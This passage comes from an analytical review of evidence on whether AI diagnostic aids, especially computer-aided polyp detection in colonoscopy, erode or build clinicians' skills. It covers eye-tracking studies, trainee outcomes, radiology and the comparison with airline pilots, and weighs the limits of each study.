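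However, the clips without polyps all contained false marks, which participants looked at for nearly half the time the marks were on screen. Participants' eyes may have travelled less because the marks held their attention, rather than because they had stopped searching. To separate these explanations, researchers would need clips with no marks. Shorter eye travel isn't necessarily worse either. In clips of fixed length, it means the eyes moved more slowly on average, and *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, a reanalysis of data from a randomised trial, linked slow eye movements to finding adenomas.

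A caption in Healthcare in Europe's *Diagnostic assistant systems* makes the stronger claim that participants paid less attention to unmarked areas because they relied on the AI. The heat map above it shows where one experienced viewer and one novice looked during a single clip, so it illustrates the claim but is poor evidence for it.

Troya and colleagues conclude that the aid could cause deskilling, but they measured gaze only during the experiment. They didn't test whether anyone searched less widely after a period of using the aid, and the Nottingham recordings of mammogram readers have the same limitation.

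There is better evidence that where endoscopists look affects what they find. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes a study by Lami and colleagues in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses while withdrawing the endoscope. Those who looked more at the outer parts of the view tended to have higher polyp detection rates. This is only a correlation, and skill may explain both where they looked and how many polyps they found.

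The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes EYE-SIGHT, a randomised trial that tested the idea more directly. Its 400 patients had either an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which the endoscopist received feedback from an eye tracker. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with feedback and 39.2% without it, and endoscopists found an average of 1.34 and 0.95 adenomas per colonoscopy respectively. Feedback may also make endoscopists more careful in general, so the gain may not come entirely from looking at the periphery. But if computer-aided detection does narrow their search, this kind of training might correct it.

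Researchers have also begun to record gaze in live examinations, where the endoscopist controls the camera. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) includes 80 live segments, 43 with CADe and 37 without. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection (Discovery System)* lists a completed study of 52 patients at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Comparing aided with unaided gaze will show how the aid affects gaze while it is on, but not whether it changes how endoscopists search without it.

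### Radiology and other specialties

Evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after a period of using it comes mostly from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its main findings on nine primary studies, of which only the Polish study measured this. There may be others, because a single author chose the nine and left out the Japanese and Norwegian results.

Part of the reason may be the number of patients needed. If using AI lowered radiologists' unaided sensitivity in breast screening from 85% to 80%, researchers would need about 900 cancers in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. That means about 150,000 mammograms per period if 6 in 1,000 women have cancer. Detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate as large as the one in the Polish study would take only about 800 colonoscopies per period.

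Radiologists could instead read test sets that contain many cancers, one before they start using the aid and an equally difficult one some months later. A second group would read both sets without using the aid in between, to show how much performance changes anyway. The same design would work for pathologists reading tissue slides and dermatologists reading photographs of skin. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment didn't work alone again after using the aid, so the results can't show whether it changed their unaided estimates.

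Some research that uses the word "deskilling" measures how clinicians perform with AI support, not whether repeated use erodes their skill. In Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), *Upskilling or deskilling?*, eight radiology residents scored how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI output available on request and 50 with it always on screen. When they had the choice, they asked for it in 70% of cases. The residents made smaller errors with AI support and agreed with one another more closely. Their agreement was 0.665 without AI, 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always visible, where 1 is perfect agreement.

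Easier images don't seem to explain the improvement, since five experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the sets used with AI. Savardi and colleagues also report that the residents resisted the program's large errors and call this resilience to deskilling, but in this report's terms it is resistance to automation bias. The residents would have had to score another set without AI afterwards to show whether they had learned or lost anything.

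Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial showed no obvious decline in the sessions without AI, but the trial has no readings from before they started using the program, so it could have missed an early loss of skill.

Publications in other areas of imaging mostly describe deskilling as an open question. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study of a Swedish hospital, says that more research is needed on how, or how far, it occurs in radiology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers, who perform ultrasound examinations, and that the concern comes from other types of imaging and from general theory. In a US survey reported by Lenharo, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on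 AI, but these are opinions rather than measurements of performance.

### What an aid can teach

The study of Polish trainees by Orzeszko and colleagues provides evidence against such an erosion of skill. Three endoscopists had trained with ENDO-AID, the program used in the Polish clinics where detection fell, and three had trained without an aid. All six had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers compared their first 1,000 examinations without AI after training.

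| Unaided examinations | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Found at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The confidence interval for the difference in ADR runs from 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points. It is narrow because it is based on 6,000 patients, but only six endoscopists examined them. Even if training made no difference, the three most able of the six would all be in the CADe group one time in 20 by chance. The difference in advanced adenomas was not significant, and that result was missing for 27% of examinations.

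The longer withdrawal time suggests how training with an aid could help. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts, including false ones, got trainees into the habit of inspecting the bowel wall closely, which they kept when working alone. If so, the aid taught them how to search but did not necessarily make them better at recognizing polyps. This explanation is uncertain because withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. It also may not apply to experts, who have already formed their habits.

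An aid might teach recognition better if it gave its output after the trainee had tried to read the image herself. Suppose a trainee reports a chest X-ray as normal, and the aid then marks a nodule behind the collarbone. If she looks again and agrees, she learns that she missed it and where she should have looked. If the mark had been there from the start, she would probably have thought the nodule was obvious and never found out that she would have missed it. She would also have practised judging a marked place instead of searching the whole image.

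In live colonoscopy, CADe usually doesn't give endoscopists time to find a polyp on their own first. In Troya's experiment, the program marked a polyp a median of 1.16 seconds after it appeared, while people working alone took 2.97 seconds to report one. The 2.97 seconds included pressing a button, so viewers may have noticed the polyp earlier, but the mark would often still have come first. If the Polish trainees did benefit from CADe, people can also learn from marks shown during the search, perhaps more about searching carefully than about recognizing polyps.

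In earlier research cited by Orzeszko and colleagues, trainees who received feedback reached the far end of the colon sooner and saw more of the bowel wall. AI feedback during simulated colonoscopy also improved trainees' performance. But much of this research concerns handling the endoscope, and none of it compares feedback after an attempt with marks shown beforehand. A trial could make that comparison by assigning trainees to one or the other and then testing everyone on new images without AI.

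Feedback from a diagnostic aid can also teach trainees its errors. If a trainee correctly calls a shadow harmless and the aid then marks it as suspicious, she may learn to misread similar shadows. For training, hospitals could use old cases in which a biopsy or later scans have settled the diagnosis, and show trainees that diagnosis instead of the aid's output.

### Trainees who may never acquire the skill

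Some researchers worry less about experts losing skill than about "never-skilling", in which people who train with an aid never learn to do the task without it. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this, because a beginner has no skill to lose. Researchers need to compare trainees who learn with the aid to trainees who learn without it, and test both groups unaided.

Much of the case for never-skilling is opinion. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which labels itself Level V evidence (expert opinion), argues that over-reliance may be especially harmful to early-career physicians, who learn through hands-on experience. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same possibility for sonographers who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI, and adds that they might be unable to recognise the AI's mistakes. Troya and colleagues suggest that CADe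 could stop trainees from learning to look along the sides and bottom of the screen, as endoscopists with high detection rates do, but they didn't follow any trainees to test this.

The Norwegian study and the comparison of six Polish trainees address the question more directly, and neither found harm. But even the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used the aid, so they had learned the basics without AI.

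The clearest experimental support comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant group did particularly badly on questions that required finding errors in code.

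This fits the idea that people learn less when help comes before their own attempt. But an assistant that writes code does more of the work than a program that marks a polyp, which the trainee still has to examine and remove. The trial also tested learning from a single task, whereas a training programme gives trainees hundreds of chances to catch up.

### The comparison with pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than image readers have. Casner and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their cognitive skills. Pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

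Colonoscopy also has a manual part. If the comparison holds, endoscopists who use CADe should still steer the endoscope well but may pay less attention to what they see. Mind-wandering also fits the suggestion that the Polish endoscopists had become less focused when working without the aid.

The comparison with pilots is weaker for radiology and pathology, which have little that corresponds to flying by hand. Recognising a tumour depends on having seen many examples and is not much like planning the next step of a flight. The results from pilots don't show whether such an ability fades quickly or hardly at all.

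Pilots and radiologists also differ in how much practice they get. A pilot using the autopilot may not steer for hours, while a radiologist using a detection aid still looks at every image and makes every diagnosis, so she should keep more of her skill than the comparison suggests. This is less true when software reduces the number of images that radiologists read, as in the Swedish trial.

Slow feedback may make the risk greater for radiologists than for pilots. A pilot flying by hand can soon see from the instruments if the aircraft has drifted off course. A radiologist who misses a small cancer may not find out for a year or more, and by then she may have read thousands of other images the same way.

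Studies of other technologies have found both lost and improved skills. Lenharo describes accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than ten years and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The accountants had left whole tasks to the software for years, while the students were still being taught mathematics. The studies don't settle which of these differences matters most.
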